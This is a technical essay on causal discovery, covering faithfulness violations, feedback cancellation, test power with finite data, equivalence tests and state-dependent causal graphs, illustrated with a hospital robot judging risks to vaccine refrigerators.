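Suppose the engine's workload changes briefly, and the governor has had time to respond by the hundredth time step. A chain of arrows leads from the disturbance through the engine's speed and the angle of the arms to the speed at step 100. If the governor works properly, that speed is uncorrelated with the disturbance. Weinberger argues that this happens because influence fails to carry along a chain, not because two opposing routes cancel, so the measure-zero argument does not apply. He expects such failures to be widespread, since even a damped pendulum returns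 to rest after a push.

A lasting change in workload has a lasting effect on the speed of an engine with a governor. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, criticises the common description of the governor as keeping that speed constant. The angle of the arms both registers the speed and sets the valve, so the valve can stay further open only if the engine runs a little slower. Engineers call this proportional control. A car's cruise control can return the car to its original speed because it also adds up past errors, as the refrigerator's compressor does in our example. If the compressor's effort were only 8 times Y, Y would settle at 0.08X, a fifth of its value without regulation, and an analyst could detect that remaining dependence in a long log.

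Despite these failures, Weinberger does not think that homeostasis undermines causal inference. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat affects the room's temperature for a few minutes, but he denies that it is a cause of the temperature in the longer run. A graph of short-term changes should include the oven's influence, but a graph of the system at equilibrium can omit it. Both graphs can be correct if each is used at its own time scale.

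This answer works for the hospital only if the protected variable has the same time scale as the graph. A brief warm spell at noon may not matter if V is the vaccines' temperature at midnight, but it does matter if V is the highest temperature of the day. The answer also assumes that the regulator can bring the system back to equilibrium, which a compressor at its limit cannot do.

### Effects that change sign

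*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes how an influence can vanish from the data even if the system never settles down. In many nonlinear systems, the effect of X on Y depends on a hidden state S and may be positive in some states and negative in others. Data that omit S show an average over the states, weighted by how much time the system spends in each, so opposite effects can largely cancel.

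The paper's example is an ecosystem that alternates between collapse and recovery, with X as the number of predators and Y as the growth rate of their prey. The paper says that the effect of predators changes sign between the phases, so X and Y may look almost independent if each phase takes up half the time. But the details do not support this change of sign. Predators suppress the prey during the collapse, and a decline in predators lets the prey recover, so fewer predators mean more prey in both phases.

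A clearer example is a vaccine refrigerator whose controller has two modes. In day mode, the vaccines are a degree warmer than usual when the corridor is warm and a degree cooler when it is cool. In night mode, the controller overcorrects and reverses both effects. If each mode runs half the time and nobody records which is on, the vaccines are warmer than usual half the time, whether the corridor is warm or cool. This has the same structure as the exclusive-or example, with the mode in place of the coin.

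The cancellation still depends on the time spent in each mode. If day mode runs 60 percent of the time, the vaccines are warm 60 percent of the time when the corridor is warm and 40 percent of the time when it is cool. The paper accepts that exact cancellation is relatively rare, but argues that near-cancellation arises naturally from how nonlinear systems behave, without finely tuned weights. That is plausible for systems that move regularly between opposite phases, but the paper does not measure how often real systems do so.

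Recording the mode would reveal the dependence. If the mode can't be recorded, the paper suggests convergent cross mapping, which tests whether the history of one variable contains enough information to recover the state of another. Either way, the robot should not rely on the average, because if the corridor reaches 45°C during the day, the refrigerator will be in day mode and the corridor's heat will warm the vaccines.

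### Which violations the data reveal

Some violations of faithfulness can be detected from the data. Spirtes and Zhang call a violation detectable if no graph satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness for the observed probabilities.

Weinberger's 2017 paper gives an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb, so he sets off a bomb with his left hand. The bite changes which hand he uses, but the explosion depends only on whether he uses either hand. The bite and the explosion are therefore independent whether or not we know what he did with his hands. A chain or a fork cannot explain independence without that knowledge, and a collider cannot explain independence with it, so the data show that something is wrong. Missing this directed path would not make a certificate false, because the bite has no influence on the explosion.

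The refrigerator with the outside sensor is more dangerous because its cancellation is undetectable. Its false graph, X→M←Y, satisfies both conditions. But Weinberger points out that, in triangles of this kind, recording one more variable can make the cancellation detectable. Suppose all the heat from the corridor passes through the refrigerator's wall, and the engineer records the wall's temperature, H. The paths are now X→H→Y and X→M→Y, and each variable has some independent variation.

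If the effects still cancel, X and Y are independent when we know nothing else. They are also independent when we know both H and M, because those variables carry all the influence between them. The PC algorithm uses only the first set it finds that makes two variables independent. Here that set is empty, so PC wrongly labels both H and M as colliders between X and Y. A variant, Conservative PC, checks further sets and marks the triples X-H-Y and X-M-Y as ambiguous. *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (2022) describes Conservative PC as avoiding definite causal claims where it detects this kind of faithfulness violation.

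Besides reporting a problem, the cautious method can show that a causal path exists. H and M are independent once we know X, but they are dependent given any set that includes Y. This makes Y a collider between them, with arrows H→Y and M→Y. The same tests show that X is not a collider between H and M, so X must have an arrow to H, M or both. Every remaining graph therefore contains a directed path from the corridor to the vaccines, so the robot correctly refuses to clear the hot corridor.

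That conclusion relies on a weaker assumption than full faithfulness. Researchers have split faithfulness into parts so that programs can assume some and test others.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Adjacency-faithfulness | Two variables joined by an arrow are dependent given every set of the others |
| Orientation-faithfulness | If A and B are both joined to K but not to each other, they are dependent given every set that includes K if K is a collider between them, and given every set that omits K if it is not |
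| Triangle-faithfulness | The same requirement holds when A and B are joined to each other as well as to K |
| Minimality | Removing any arrow from the true graph would violate the Markov condition |

The refrigerator with the recorded wall violates orientation-faithfulness, and the tests reveal this violation if the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness hold. Spirtes and Zhang report a stronger result from their 2008 work, that every violation of faithfulness is detectable if the Markov condition, minimality and triangle-faithfulness hold.

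They use this result in a program that treats most missing lines as provisional. When the program finds two variables independent, it first marks them "apparently nonadjacent", and it changes the label to "definitely nonadjacent" only if further tests support the change. A robot that uses such a program should treat every provisionally missing line as a possible arrow. The extra tests can require a lot of computation, since the number of graphs to check may double with each ambiguous triple.

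None of these changes helps with the original refrigerator, where nobody recorded the wall. It violates triangle-faithfulness, but its data look like those of a system that satisfies it. Weinberger notes that frugality, a weaker principle that favours graphs with the fewest arrows, also gives the wrong answer, because the true graph has three arrows and the false one has two. The engineer needs other evidence, such as an experiment or the location of the compressor's sensor.

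### Cancellation in experiments

Experiments can remove one kind of cancellation. Spirtes and colleagues discuss an imaginary medical example that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951. In it, 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated patients survive, so treatment and survival are independent. But 62 percent of treated men survive, compared with 57 percent of untreated men, and 44 percent of treated women survive, compared with 40 percent of untreated women. Women survive less often than men and receive the treatment more often, which hides its benefit in the combined figures.

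If researchers assigned the treatment by tossing a coin, sex would no longer affect who received it. With the survival rates in Simpson's table, about 51 percent of treated patients and 47 percent of untreated patients would survive. The experiment would reveal the treatment's effect because the cancellation came from a common cause, sex.

Both of the refrigerator's routes begin at the corridor, so setting the corridor's temperature leaves them intact. If the engineer uses a blower to warm the corridor by one degree, the compressor's extra effort rises by 0.8 and the vaccines stay at their usual temperature. Randomising the days and repeating the trial a thousand times would not change the result. To conclude from this result that no directed path exists, she needs to assume an experimental version of faithfulness, under which setting X always changes Y's distribution if there is a directed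 path from X to Y.

She can avoid that assumption for this route by holding the compressor's effort constant. Each extra degree in the corridor then warms the vaccines by 0.4 degrees. She must already suspect the compressor to do this, because holding an unrelated appliance constant would leave the cancellation in place. She could also heat the corridor to the temperature the robot predicts. When the corridor is 10 degrees warmer than usual, the compressor reaches its limit, and the corridor's influence on the vaccines appears even if no one knows what was hiding it.

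An effect can also be missed because of when it is measured. Weinberger's 2025 paper uses the example of a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. Widening the drain makes water flow out faster at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow again equals the inflow. Someone who measured only the final outflow would find that drain size had no effect on it, although the water would be permanently shallower.

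In the hospital, the engineer should therefore read the refrigerator's thermometer from the moment she starts the blower, and also record the compressor's power. Even if feedback has returned the vaccines to their usual temperature, the compressor will still be working harder while the corridor is hot, and she can tell from its power how much capacity remains.

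## Finite data: when a failed test is taken for a missing arrow

An arrow can be missed even when nothing cancels, because the log is too short. Programs such as PC and FCI run a statistical test for dependence between two variables and delete the line between them if the test finds none, although this does not prove that the variables are independent. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists correct test decisions among the assumptions of these methods, alongside the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. It also ties their reliability to the power of the tests, the probability of detecting a dependence that exists. A program that uses tests with low power deletes real arrows, and the robot then issues certificates that it should refuse.

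### A weak effect in 500 records

Suppose the weather does not reach the store room, but the corridor warms the vaccines slightly. The correlation between the corridor and vaccine temperatures is 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The hospital has a 500-day log.

With 500 records and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the usual test rejects the null hypothesis of zero correlation only if the estimate is at least about 0.088 from zero. Estimates scatter around the true value of 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so only about 20 percent of such logs produce an estimate that far from zero. In the other 80 percent, the program deletes a real arrow. To detect the effect 95 percent of the time, the hospital would need about 5,200 daily records, which would take more than 14 years to collect.

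*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that researchers in practice assert independence based on such tests. The test's significance level limits how often the program keeps a line between unrelated variables, but not how often it deletes a real arrow, and a stricter level makes it delete real arrows more often. At the 1 percent level, the test would detect the corridor's effect only 7 percent of the time. Malinsky says that levels of 1 percent and below are common in research with these programs.

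A correlation as small as 0.05 can matter. Suppose that the corridor averages 25°C and that the corridor and vaccine temperatures each have a standard deviation of one degree. Each extra degree in the corridor then warms the vaccines by 0.05 degrees. If that rate holds up to 45°C, a corridor at that temperature warms the vaccines by one degree.

PC also tests each pair of variables repeatedly, first with no other variable known, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. It deletes the line between the pair the first time a test finds no dependence. With five variables, PC may run eight tests on a pair. If each test has a 95 percent chance of detecting a real arrow, the chance that PC deletes the arrow is 5 percent if the tests always fail together and 40 percent if no two ever fail together. A long path is more likely to be lost than a single arrow, because deleting any one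 of its arrows breaks it. If PC has a 90 percent chance of keeping each of four arrows, independently of the others, it keeps the whole path only 66 percent of the time.

### Why a longer log gives no guarantee

A long enough log will reveal any particular dependence, but we do not know in advance how long is enough. Zhang and Spirtes (2012, first published in 2003) distinguish two kinds of reliability in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each system that meets its assumptions, the probability of error approaches zero as records accumulate. It is uniformly consistent if the highest probability of error across all those systems approaches zero, so that one sample size is enough for every system. When the question is whether an effect exists, the worst case covers only effects above some fixed size, since no log can detect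 an arbitrarily small one. Without uniform consistency, the error rate at a given sample size depends on the effect strengths we are trying to learn.

Robins and colleagues (2003) showed that PC and many similar programs are pointwise but not uniformly consistent under faithfulness. Suppose the walls of the refrigerator with the outside sensor let through 0.41 degrees for each extra degree in the corridor, instead of the 0.4 that the compressor removes. The two effects no longer cancel exactly, so faithfulness holds. But the correlation between corridor and vaccine temperatures is only 0.025, and the engineer would need about 21,000 records for a 95 percent chance of detecting it. If the walls let through 0.401 degrees, she would need about two million.

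However long the log is, some refrigerator has a mismatch too small to show in it. Its data look almost exactly like data from a system in which the corridor does not affect the vaccines at all. A method that reliably finds no arrow in that system will therefore also find none in the refrigerator, where the direct effect is above 0.4 and appears in full if the compressor stops. According to Zhang and Spirtes, the proof of the general result depends on pairs of systems like these.

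The result applies when nobody knows the order of the variables, or when there may be hidden common causes. Suppose the engineer knows that the corridor acts on the compressor, that both act on the vaccines, and that nothing hidden affects any two of them. She can then look for the corridor's direct effect among days with the same compressor effort, where it has its full size. Knowing the order does not help her detect an effect that is weak to begin with.

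### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes recover an error bound by assuming a stronger condition on partial correlations. The partial correlation of two variables given a set of others is their correlation after we remove the linear influence of that set. In a linear system with normally distributed errors, it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given the set.

For a threshold λ between 0 and 1, the system is λ-strong-faithful if, whenever a set of variables fails to d-separate two others in the true graph, the partial correlation of those two given the set is greater than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness. With λ = 0.05, a log of about 5,200 records gives each test at least a 95 percent chance of detecting any dependence the graph implies. Zhang and Spirtes prove that the standard programs are then uniformly consistent without modification.

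Zhang and Spirtes also propose a weaker condition, the k-Constraint. It requires every partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect between them, with all variables rescaled to a standard deviation of one. A small partial correlation then implies that the direct effect is small, but not that the arrow is missing. If k is 0.5 and the partial correlation is at most 0.1, the direct effect is at most 0.2. They suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something like this when they drop statistically insignificant variables from a causal analysis.

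The k-Constraint allows arbitrarily weak arrows, so a program that relies on it must sometimes return "no conclusion". Zhang and Spirtes use an example with the same shape as Q→C←W and C→A in the hospital's graph. The program needs the two arrows into C to work out the direction of the arrow between C and A. If the heater dial barely warms the corridor, the data cannot reliably show that the corridor affects the air conditioning, however strong that effect is. The modified program therefore gives an answer only if the arrows into C are strong enough.

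### How often random systems violate it

Strong faithfulness fails in systems where effects cancel exactly or nearly, or where an arrow is weak. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues measured how common such systems are (*Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, 2013).

They generated 10,000 random graphs for each chosen average number of neighbours per variable, and gave each arrow a weight drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. They then calculated every partial correlation, excluded those that were zero apart from rounding error, and checked whether the smallest of the rest fell below the threshold. The table gives their results for ten variables with an average of two neighbours each. The middle column gives the number of records a 5 percent test needs to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation as large as the threshold.

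| Threshold λ | Records needed | Systems that violate λ-strong-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,300 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 130,000 | about 90 percent |
| 0.001 | about 13 million | about 70 percent |

The shares were larger for graphs with more variables or more arrows, partly because these graphs give the tests more chances to fail. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to condition on, which makes 11,520 partial correlations. Conditioning on some of these sets can hide a real effect. Suppose a hot corridor warms the vaccines, and a hot corridor and warm vaccines both raise the store room's power consumption. Among days with the same power consumption, a hot corridor suggests cooler vaccines, because something must have offset the corridor's effect on power. This association can offset the real warming, and PC may then delete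 the arrow from corridor to vaccines. In the formula that Uhler and colleagues give for three variables, the partial correlation is zero exactly when the direct effect equals the product of the two effects on power, for example 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5.

The shape of the graph matters as much as its size. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on the share of violations for three shapes. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, the bound is 9 percent for a tree, in which only one route joins any two variables, and 37 percent for a single ring. The bound is above 99.9 percent when one variable affects eight others that all affect the tenth. In a tree, a partial correlation is small only if some weight is small, so excluding weights near zero removed most of the violations. In the graph with eight parallel routes, excluding those weights made hardly any difference, because large effects along different routes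 can nearly cancel each other. Parallel routes are common in a building where many appliances share power and air.

A system counts as a violation if even one dependence is weak, and that dependence may have nothing to do with the corridor or the vaccines, so these shares are not error rates. PC also doesn't need every partial correlation to be large, although Uhler and colleagues found only slightly fewer violations when they counted just the partial correlations between directly connected variables, given small sets of others. The shares also depend on drawing the weights evenly. Uhler and colleagues point out that there would be more violations if more weights were near zero, and fewer if more were near −1 and 1. Nobody knows how the weights are distributed in hospitals. Still, the figures show that we cannot take strong faithfulness for granted, even with millions of records.

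### Reversing the test

The usual program deletes a line whenever the test fails to find a dependence, even if the test was weak. Malinsky's version deletes a line only after rejecting the null hypothesis that the correlation is at least δ in size, where δ is a chosen tolerance. This is called an equivalence test, and medical statisticians use it in clinical trials. If the log is too short to reject the null hypothesis, the program keeps the line, which is the safe error for a certificate.

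For normally distributed variables, the calculation uses Fisher's transformation, z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which makes the scatter of an estimated correlation r nearly the same whatever its true value. With n records and s other variables held fixed, a test at the 5 percent level deletes the line if

√(n − s − 3) × (z(δ) − |z(r)|) ≥ 1.64.

With 500 records, no other variables and a tolerance of 0.1, an estimate of 0 makes the left side 2.24, and the program deletes the line. An estimate of 0.05 makes the left side 1.12, and the line stays. With these settings, the program deletes a line only when the estimate is within about 0.027 of zero. The same formula shows how often each test would delete the line for a given true correlation.

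| True correlation | Usual test deletes the line | Reversed test deletes the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 percent | 45 percent |
| 0.05 | 80 percent | 26 percent |
| 0.1 | 39 percent | 5 percent |

The reversed test limits the error that invalidates certificates, but it recognises fewer than half of the truly missing arrows. Its 5 percent limit also applies only to dependences at least as large as the tolerance. In the example of the corridor that averages 25°C, a correlation of 0.05 meant one degree of warming at 45°C, so an engineer who cannot accept that much warming needs a tolerance no higher than 0.05. With 500 records, the left side of the formula is then at most 1.12, and the test cannot delete the line even if the estimate is exactly zero. She would need about 1,100 records for the test to be able to delete it at all, and about 3,400 for an 80 percent chance of recognising a missing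 arrow.

Malinsky proves that, with enough records, the learned graph will almost certainly contain every true connection. The proof assumes faithfulness and a tolerance no larger than the smallest nonzero partial correlation, so it still depends on a form of strong faithfulness. The reversed test also doesn't help when two effects cancel exactly.

### Results on simulated and real data

Malinsky simulated linear systems of ten variables with an average of about seven neighbours each, much denser than the graphs in Uhler and colleagues' table. With the usual test, PC missed up to 40 percent of the true connections, even in large samples and even at the lenient significance levels of 0.20 and 0.40. In one example with 6,400 records, the true graph had 30 of the 45 possible connections. PC kept 19 with the usual test and 38 with the reversed test.

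He also tried choosing the tolerance from the data. The program raises the tolerance step by step, learning graphs from random subsets of the records. In theory, each step should only remove lines, so the program stops once this no longer holds in more than 90 percent of the subsets. With 500 records, the chosen tolerance was about 0.077, and the reversed test still missed 21 percent of the true connections. With 5,000 records, it missed 14 percent. Some misses are expected because the 5 percent limit applies to each test separately and a line has to survive many tests.

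The most important number for a certificate is how many of the deleted lines were real. In Malinsky's results for 500 records, the systems averaged 35 true connections, and the program kept about 31 of the 45 possible lines and deleted about 14. It missed 21 percent of the true connections, so about seven of the 14 deleted lines were real. A robot that treated each deletion as proof of no direct effect would have been wrong about half the time. Most pairs in these systems are connected, so a deleted line is more likely to be a mistake than in a sparse graph.

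In a related simulation, Malinsky ran PC with the usual test and partial information about the order of the variables. It mostly returned a single graph instead of a set, but that graph was often wrong. Searching every graph in the set for a directed path gives no protection if the only graph in the set is wrong.

Malinsky then applied both tests to records from 3,255 adults aged 65 or over in an American health survey, to see whether PFNA, an industrial chemical found in blood, affects blood sugar. After he adjusted for age, sex, marital status and survey year, eight variables remained, with 28 possible lines between them. The usual test at the 5 percent level deleted 20 of these lines and left PFNA d-separated from blood sugar, a result that he says would "strain credulity". The reversed test, with a tolerance of 0.035, deleted six. Nobody knows the true graph, so we cannot count either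 test's errors.

In the denser graph, the program could not determine the direction of any line except those into blood sugar, which Malinsky had fixed in advance. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, gave the same result. With so many lines of unknown direction, a robot searching the whole set of graphs would find a possible path between most pairs of variables and could issue few certificates. Raising the tolerance to 0.044 deleted 12 lines and determined the direction of a few others, but it also let the program ignore stronger dependences.

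Other learning methods score whole graphs by how well they fit the data instead of testing one independence at a time. Uhler and colleagues note that one such method does not need strong faithfulness but has its own requirement that effects be large enough.

### Making a weak effect easier to detect

The engineer can avoid waiting years for a longer log by making the corridor temperature vary more. A correlation depends on how much the cause varies as well as on the strength of its effect. Suppose she runs a blower on randomly chosen days and at different settings, which raises the standard deviation of the corridor temperature from one degree to four. Each degree still warms the vaccines by 0.05 degrees, but the correlation rises from 0.05 to about 0.2. With 500 records, the usual test now detects the effect 99 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. If the corridor does not affect the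 vaccines, the reversed test can use a correlation tolerance of about 0.2 for the same amount of warming, and it correctly deletes the line 99 percent of the time.

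## New values of known variables: arrows that appear outside the range seen

A blower shows the corridor's effects only at the temperatures the blower produces. The hospital's records stop at 31°C, and the robot has to judge a corridor at 45°C. The graph already has a variable for corridor temperature (C), so the robot can write the state as C = 45 and search for a path as usual. But leaving out an arrow may be correct at every recorded temperature and wrong at 45°C, which would make premise 3 of the certificate false.

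### A breaker that trips above 10 kilowatts

Suppose the air conditioning and the vaccine refrigerator share a circuit, and its breaker trips when the air conditioning draws more than 10 kilowatts. Let A be the highest load of the day and V the vaccines' temperature at midnight. The load still follows its earlier equation, but the vaccines' equation gains an invented term, g(A):

V = 5 + 0.05 × (W − 20) + g(A), where g(A) is 0 up to 10 kilowatts and 12 above that.

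On a 30°C day, the equations give these values.

| Corridor (C) | Load (A) | Vaccines (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 2.5 kW | 5.5°C |
| 31°C | 5.5 kW | 5.5°C |
| 39°C | 9.5 kW | 5.5°C |
| 41°C | 10.5 kW | 17.5°C |
| 45°C | 12.5 kW | 17.5°C |

On recorded days, the load never passes 5.5 kilowatts, and V does not depend on it. The engineer would see nothing unusual even if she added the circuit to the graph and recorded its voltage. A longer log would only strengthen the evidence that there is no arrow, even with the reversed test.

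The learned graph is still correct for the recorded days, because whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on the range of values we consider. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) defines one variable as a direct cause of another if, for at least one setting of everything else, changing the first between two values in its range would change the second. If A ranges from 0 to 5.5, no two loads give different values of V, so there is no arrow from A to V. If A ranges from 0 to 12.5, with the same structural equation, loads of 5 and 12 give different values of V, so the arrow A→V belongs in the graph.

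### Which values the graph has to cover

The robot might test for an arrow by calculating whether V responds to small changes around the predicted state. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, warn that a zero derivative at one point does not prove that an arrow is absent. For a smooth equation, the derivative would have to be zero everywhere. The test is even less reliable for the breaker, because its equation jumps. At 12.5 kilowatts, slightly more or less load makes no difference, since the refrigerator is already off. A robot that checked only small changes around 45°C would find that the corridor had no influence on the vaccines, even though it had ruined them.

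The certificate compares what happens to the vaccines with and without the state, so the arrows have to be right in both cases. Pitis and colleagues use a similar condition for their local causal model, which is restricted to some region of values. One can use it to answer a question about changing a variable if the old and new values both lie in that region.

The hot corridor also pushes the load to new values, so the region has to include those.

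| Variable | Recorded values | Values with or without the state |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor (C) | 16 to 31°C | 16 to 45°C |
| Load (A) | 0 to 5.5 kW | 0 to 12.5 kW |
| Outdoor heat (W) | −5 to 40°C | −5 to 40°C |

The robot should keep every arrow that the equations require for any values within the ranges in the right-hand column. If there is then no directed path from C to V, the substitution proof works as before, because those ranges include every value that occurs with or without the state. Here the robot keeps C→A and A→V, finds the path from C to V, and refuses.

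Learning a separate graph for each part of the range and then combining the graphs can miss an arrow. Suppose a program learns one graph for loads up to 10 kilowatts and another for loads above 10. Within each part, V depends only on the weather, so A→V is missing from both graphs and from their union, but it is needed to explain the difference between the two parts. Combining graphs is safe for A→V only if each graph covers the full range of loads and the graphs differ in some other respect, such as how the refrigerator gets its power.

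New combinations of familiar values can cause the same problem. Suppose a steriliser on the same circuit draws up to 6 kilowatts and the breaker responds to the total. The records contain days with 5.5 kilowatts of air conditioning and days with 6 kilowatts of sterilising, but no day with both. Running both at those levels draws 11.5 kilowatts and trips the breaker.

### Context-specific independence

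Whether an arrow is present can also depend on the value of another variable. Suppose the refrigerator can run on either a battery or the shared circuit, and let B indicate which one it uses. The air-conditioning load can affect the vaccines only when the refrigerator runs on the shared circuit.

Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first published in 1996, give the standard definition. A context c is a particular assignment of values to some variables, such as B = battery. X and Y are independent given Z in the context c if

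P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c) whenever P(Y, Z, c) > 0.

Ordinary conditional independence requires this for every value of the context variables, but this definition requires it only for c. The final condition exempts combinations that never occur. If the load never exceeds 5.5 kilowatts, then V and A count as independent given the weather even on the shared circuit, and the definition doesn't restrict what happens at 12.5 kilowatts.

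Boutilier and colleagues call an arrow vacuous in a context if the effect is independent of the cause there, given the effect's other direct causes. They delete the vacuous arrows and apply d-separation to what remains, and they prove that every independence found this way holds in that context. To find vacuous arrows, they write each variable's probabilities as a tree of questions. For the vaccines, the first question might be whether the refrigerator is on the battery, with a question about the load only if it is not. The load appears on no branch consistent with "battery", so A→V is vacuous there. The method can miss a vacuous arrow if the questions come in an unhelpful order, but the only consequence is that the robot may fail to get a certificate it could have had.

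The robot can use the same deletion before it searches for a directed path, provided that the vaccines' equation does not depend on the load on the battery. It is not enough that the probabilities do not depend on it. The robot can also rely on a context only if the refrigerator would be on the battery both with the state and without it. If the battery shuts itself down above 42°C, the hot corridor returns the refrigerator to the shared circuit just as the breaker trips. The graph for "battery" then does not apply, and the robot has to search a graph that contains C→B→V and C→A→V.

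### Robots that measure influence state by state

Graphs that depend on the state have become common in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Many agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The matching causal graph has arrows from variables at one time step to variables at the next.

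Pitis and colleagues explain why a single graph for all states is of little use here. Such a graph needs an arrow for every possible interaction, however unlikely. In their example, a robot's two arms are usually too far apart to interact, but because they can touch, the graph needs an arrow from each arm to the other.

Pandaram and colleagues checked this on the true equations of eight simulated robots and mechanical toys. While trained agents operated the systems, they recorded the derivative of every variable's next value with respect to every current one. In four systems, no derivative stayed at zero throughout. In the other four, 5 to 19 percent did, which is an upper bound on the share of missing arrows because the agents visited only some states. Many more derivatives were zero part of the time. When a simulated finger turned a hinged object, some were zero for 85 percent of an episode,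 and more became nonzero when the finger touched the object. So few certificates for such systems can hold in every state, and those that hold in particular states depend on knowing when contact occurs.

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure whether a robot can affect an object from its current state. Their program samples many random actions, predicts the object's next position after each one, and calculates how much the predictions differ, on average, from their mixture. The result is the mutual information between action and outcome in that state, which is zero exactly when the action does not change the distribution of outcomes.

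In the hospital example, suppose the robot can switch a blower on or off. On a mild day, the risk to the vaccines is 0.06 either way, so the measure is 0. On a day when the blower would trip the breaker, the risk is 0.90 with the blower on and 0.06 with it off. If the robot imagines each action half the time, the average risk is 0.48 and the measure is about 0.42 nats.

Seitzer and colleagues prove that finding a dependence under even one way of choosing actions shows that the agent has influence. Finding none shows a lack of influence only if every available action had some chance of being chosen. If a robot's policy never switches on the blower, the measured influence will always be zero. The measure also depends on the state, not the action taken, so an arm moving away from a nearby object still counts as having influence because another action would have made it touch the object.

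The measure was tested on two simulated tasks, sliding an object by bumping into it and picking up an object with a robot arm. The scores below give the chance that a moment with influence ranks above a moment without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Sliding | Picking up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence measure | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Unpredictability of the object's next position | 0.96 | 0.84 |
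| Contact reported by the simulator | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights, as in Pitis and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.46 |

For the robot arm, the researchers had no exact record of when influence was possible, so they estimated it from how far the arm could move in one step. Pitis and colleagues guessed which arrows were active from attention weights (last row), which are numbers inside a neural network that control how much each input contributes to a prediction. *SPARTAN* (2024) explains that this can fail because a network can predict well while giving some weight to irrelevant inputs. Its method therefore cuts connections completely and penalises the network for each one it keeps.

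### Unseen positions in a familiar context

Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, tested state-dependent graphs on states that the agent had not seen in training. Their program learns to sort combinations of state and action into up to 16 groups and, at the same time, learns one graph for each group.

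In one experiment, a robot arm had to reach a moving ball on a table that also held a box. Each object was red or black, and the ball and box attracted each other only if both were red. During training, the agent saw pairs that attracted each other and pairs that did not. In the test, at least one object was black, so the box could not affect the ball, but the box stood in a position the agent had never seen. Most methods earned average rewards of about 8.5 in training. In the test, the method that used state-dependent graphs earned 4.8, with large differences between runs, and no other method earned more than 1.3. A model given a single correct graph for all states earned only 0.95. That graph includes an arrow from box to ball, so the model used the box's position to predict the ball and failed when the position was new.

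In a second test, ten nodes changed colour according to a graph that became simpler when the first node was red. The researchers kept the first node red and added noise to other nodes that, in the simpler graph, had no influence on the ones to be predicted. With two noisy nodes, the program predicted colours correctly 66 percent of the time in one version of the task, compared with 42 percent for the best alternative and 20 percent for guessing. With six noisy nodes, its lead shrank to three percentage points, 49 percent against 46.

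These results show that leaving out an arrow can help a program handle unfamiliar values, but not that the program can detect whether the arrow is still absent at those values. The box had no influence in its new position because the designers built the simulator that way, and the program was only extrapolating from other positions. If the new position had put the box in the ball's path, the graph would have been wrong.

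The hospital robot is in the less favourable case. Hwang and colleagues' program assigns every state to the nearest group it has learned, even when the state fits none of them. It would put the corridor at 45°C in a group of ordinary days and apply a graph without A→V. An engineer could make the robot refuse when a state is far from every group, but the neural network that computes this distance was not trained on any such states.

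A learned graph can omit a rare influence even when the records contain it. Hwang and colleagues choose graphs by average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts, minus a penalty of 0.001 for each arrow. Suppose an arrow improves the log-likelihood by 2 on the days when it matters. If all days share one group, the program keeps the arrow only if those days make up more than 1 in 2,000, so it would drop an arrow that matters only when a breaker trips on 1 day in 10,000. Separate groups can isolate such days, and the theorem behind the method assumes a small enough penalty, but the user has to choose that penalty without knowing how rare the important days are. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one type of model tended to miss necessary but infrequent influences in a simulated block task. The other type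 kept more false arrows and predicted badly in unfamiliar states.

Pandaram and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks make the second error. Networks trained to predict the simulators' next state had far fewer zero derivatives than the true equations, even when the training included the true derivatives. A robot that treated every nonzero derivative as an arrow would therefore refuse to do almost anything.

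### What remains without data

A learned model still produces a number for C = 45. If it was trained only on days when the corridor made no difference to the vaccines, it will probably predict no difference at 45°C either, and the measure from Seitzer and colleagues will be close to zero. To avoid evaluating the model on actions missing from its training data, they require the actions used for the measurement to overlap with those in the data, and the same caution applies to states.

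Statisticians call the missing requirement positivity. Every value of the cause that we want to compare must have some chance of occurring, whatever the values of the variables we adjust for. *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty* (Clary, 2023), a thesis outline, lists positivity among the conditions under which causal estimates from familiar situations might carry over to novel ones. The corridor at 45°C does not meet this requirement. If 3,000 recorded days include none above 40°C, and the days are independent, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that such days make up less than about 1 in 1,000, but their rarity is no reassurance once the robot has predicted one.

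The engineer can use knowledge of the building where the records have no data. She can compare the limit printed on the breaker with the load at 45°C, which is 12.5 kilowatts if the load equation still holds, and draw A→V without waiting for a hot day. She might also reason that if each extra degree in the corridor can warm the vaccines by at most 0.02 degrees, 14 degrees beyond the records adds at most 0.28 degrees. This bound needs a physical reason why nothing trips, melts or switches off in between, because the records would look the same with or without the breaker.

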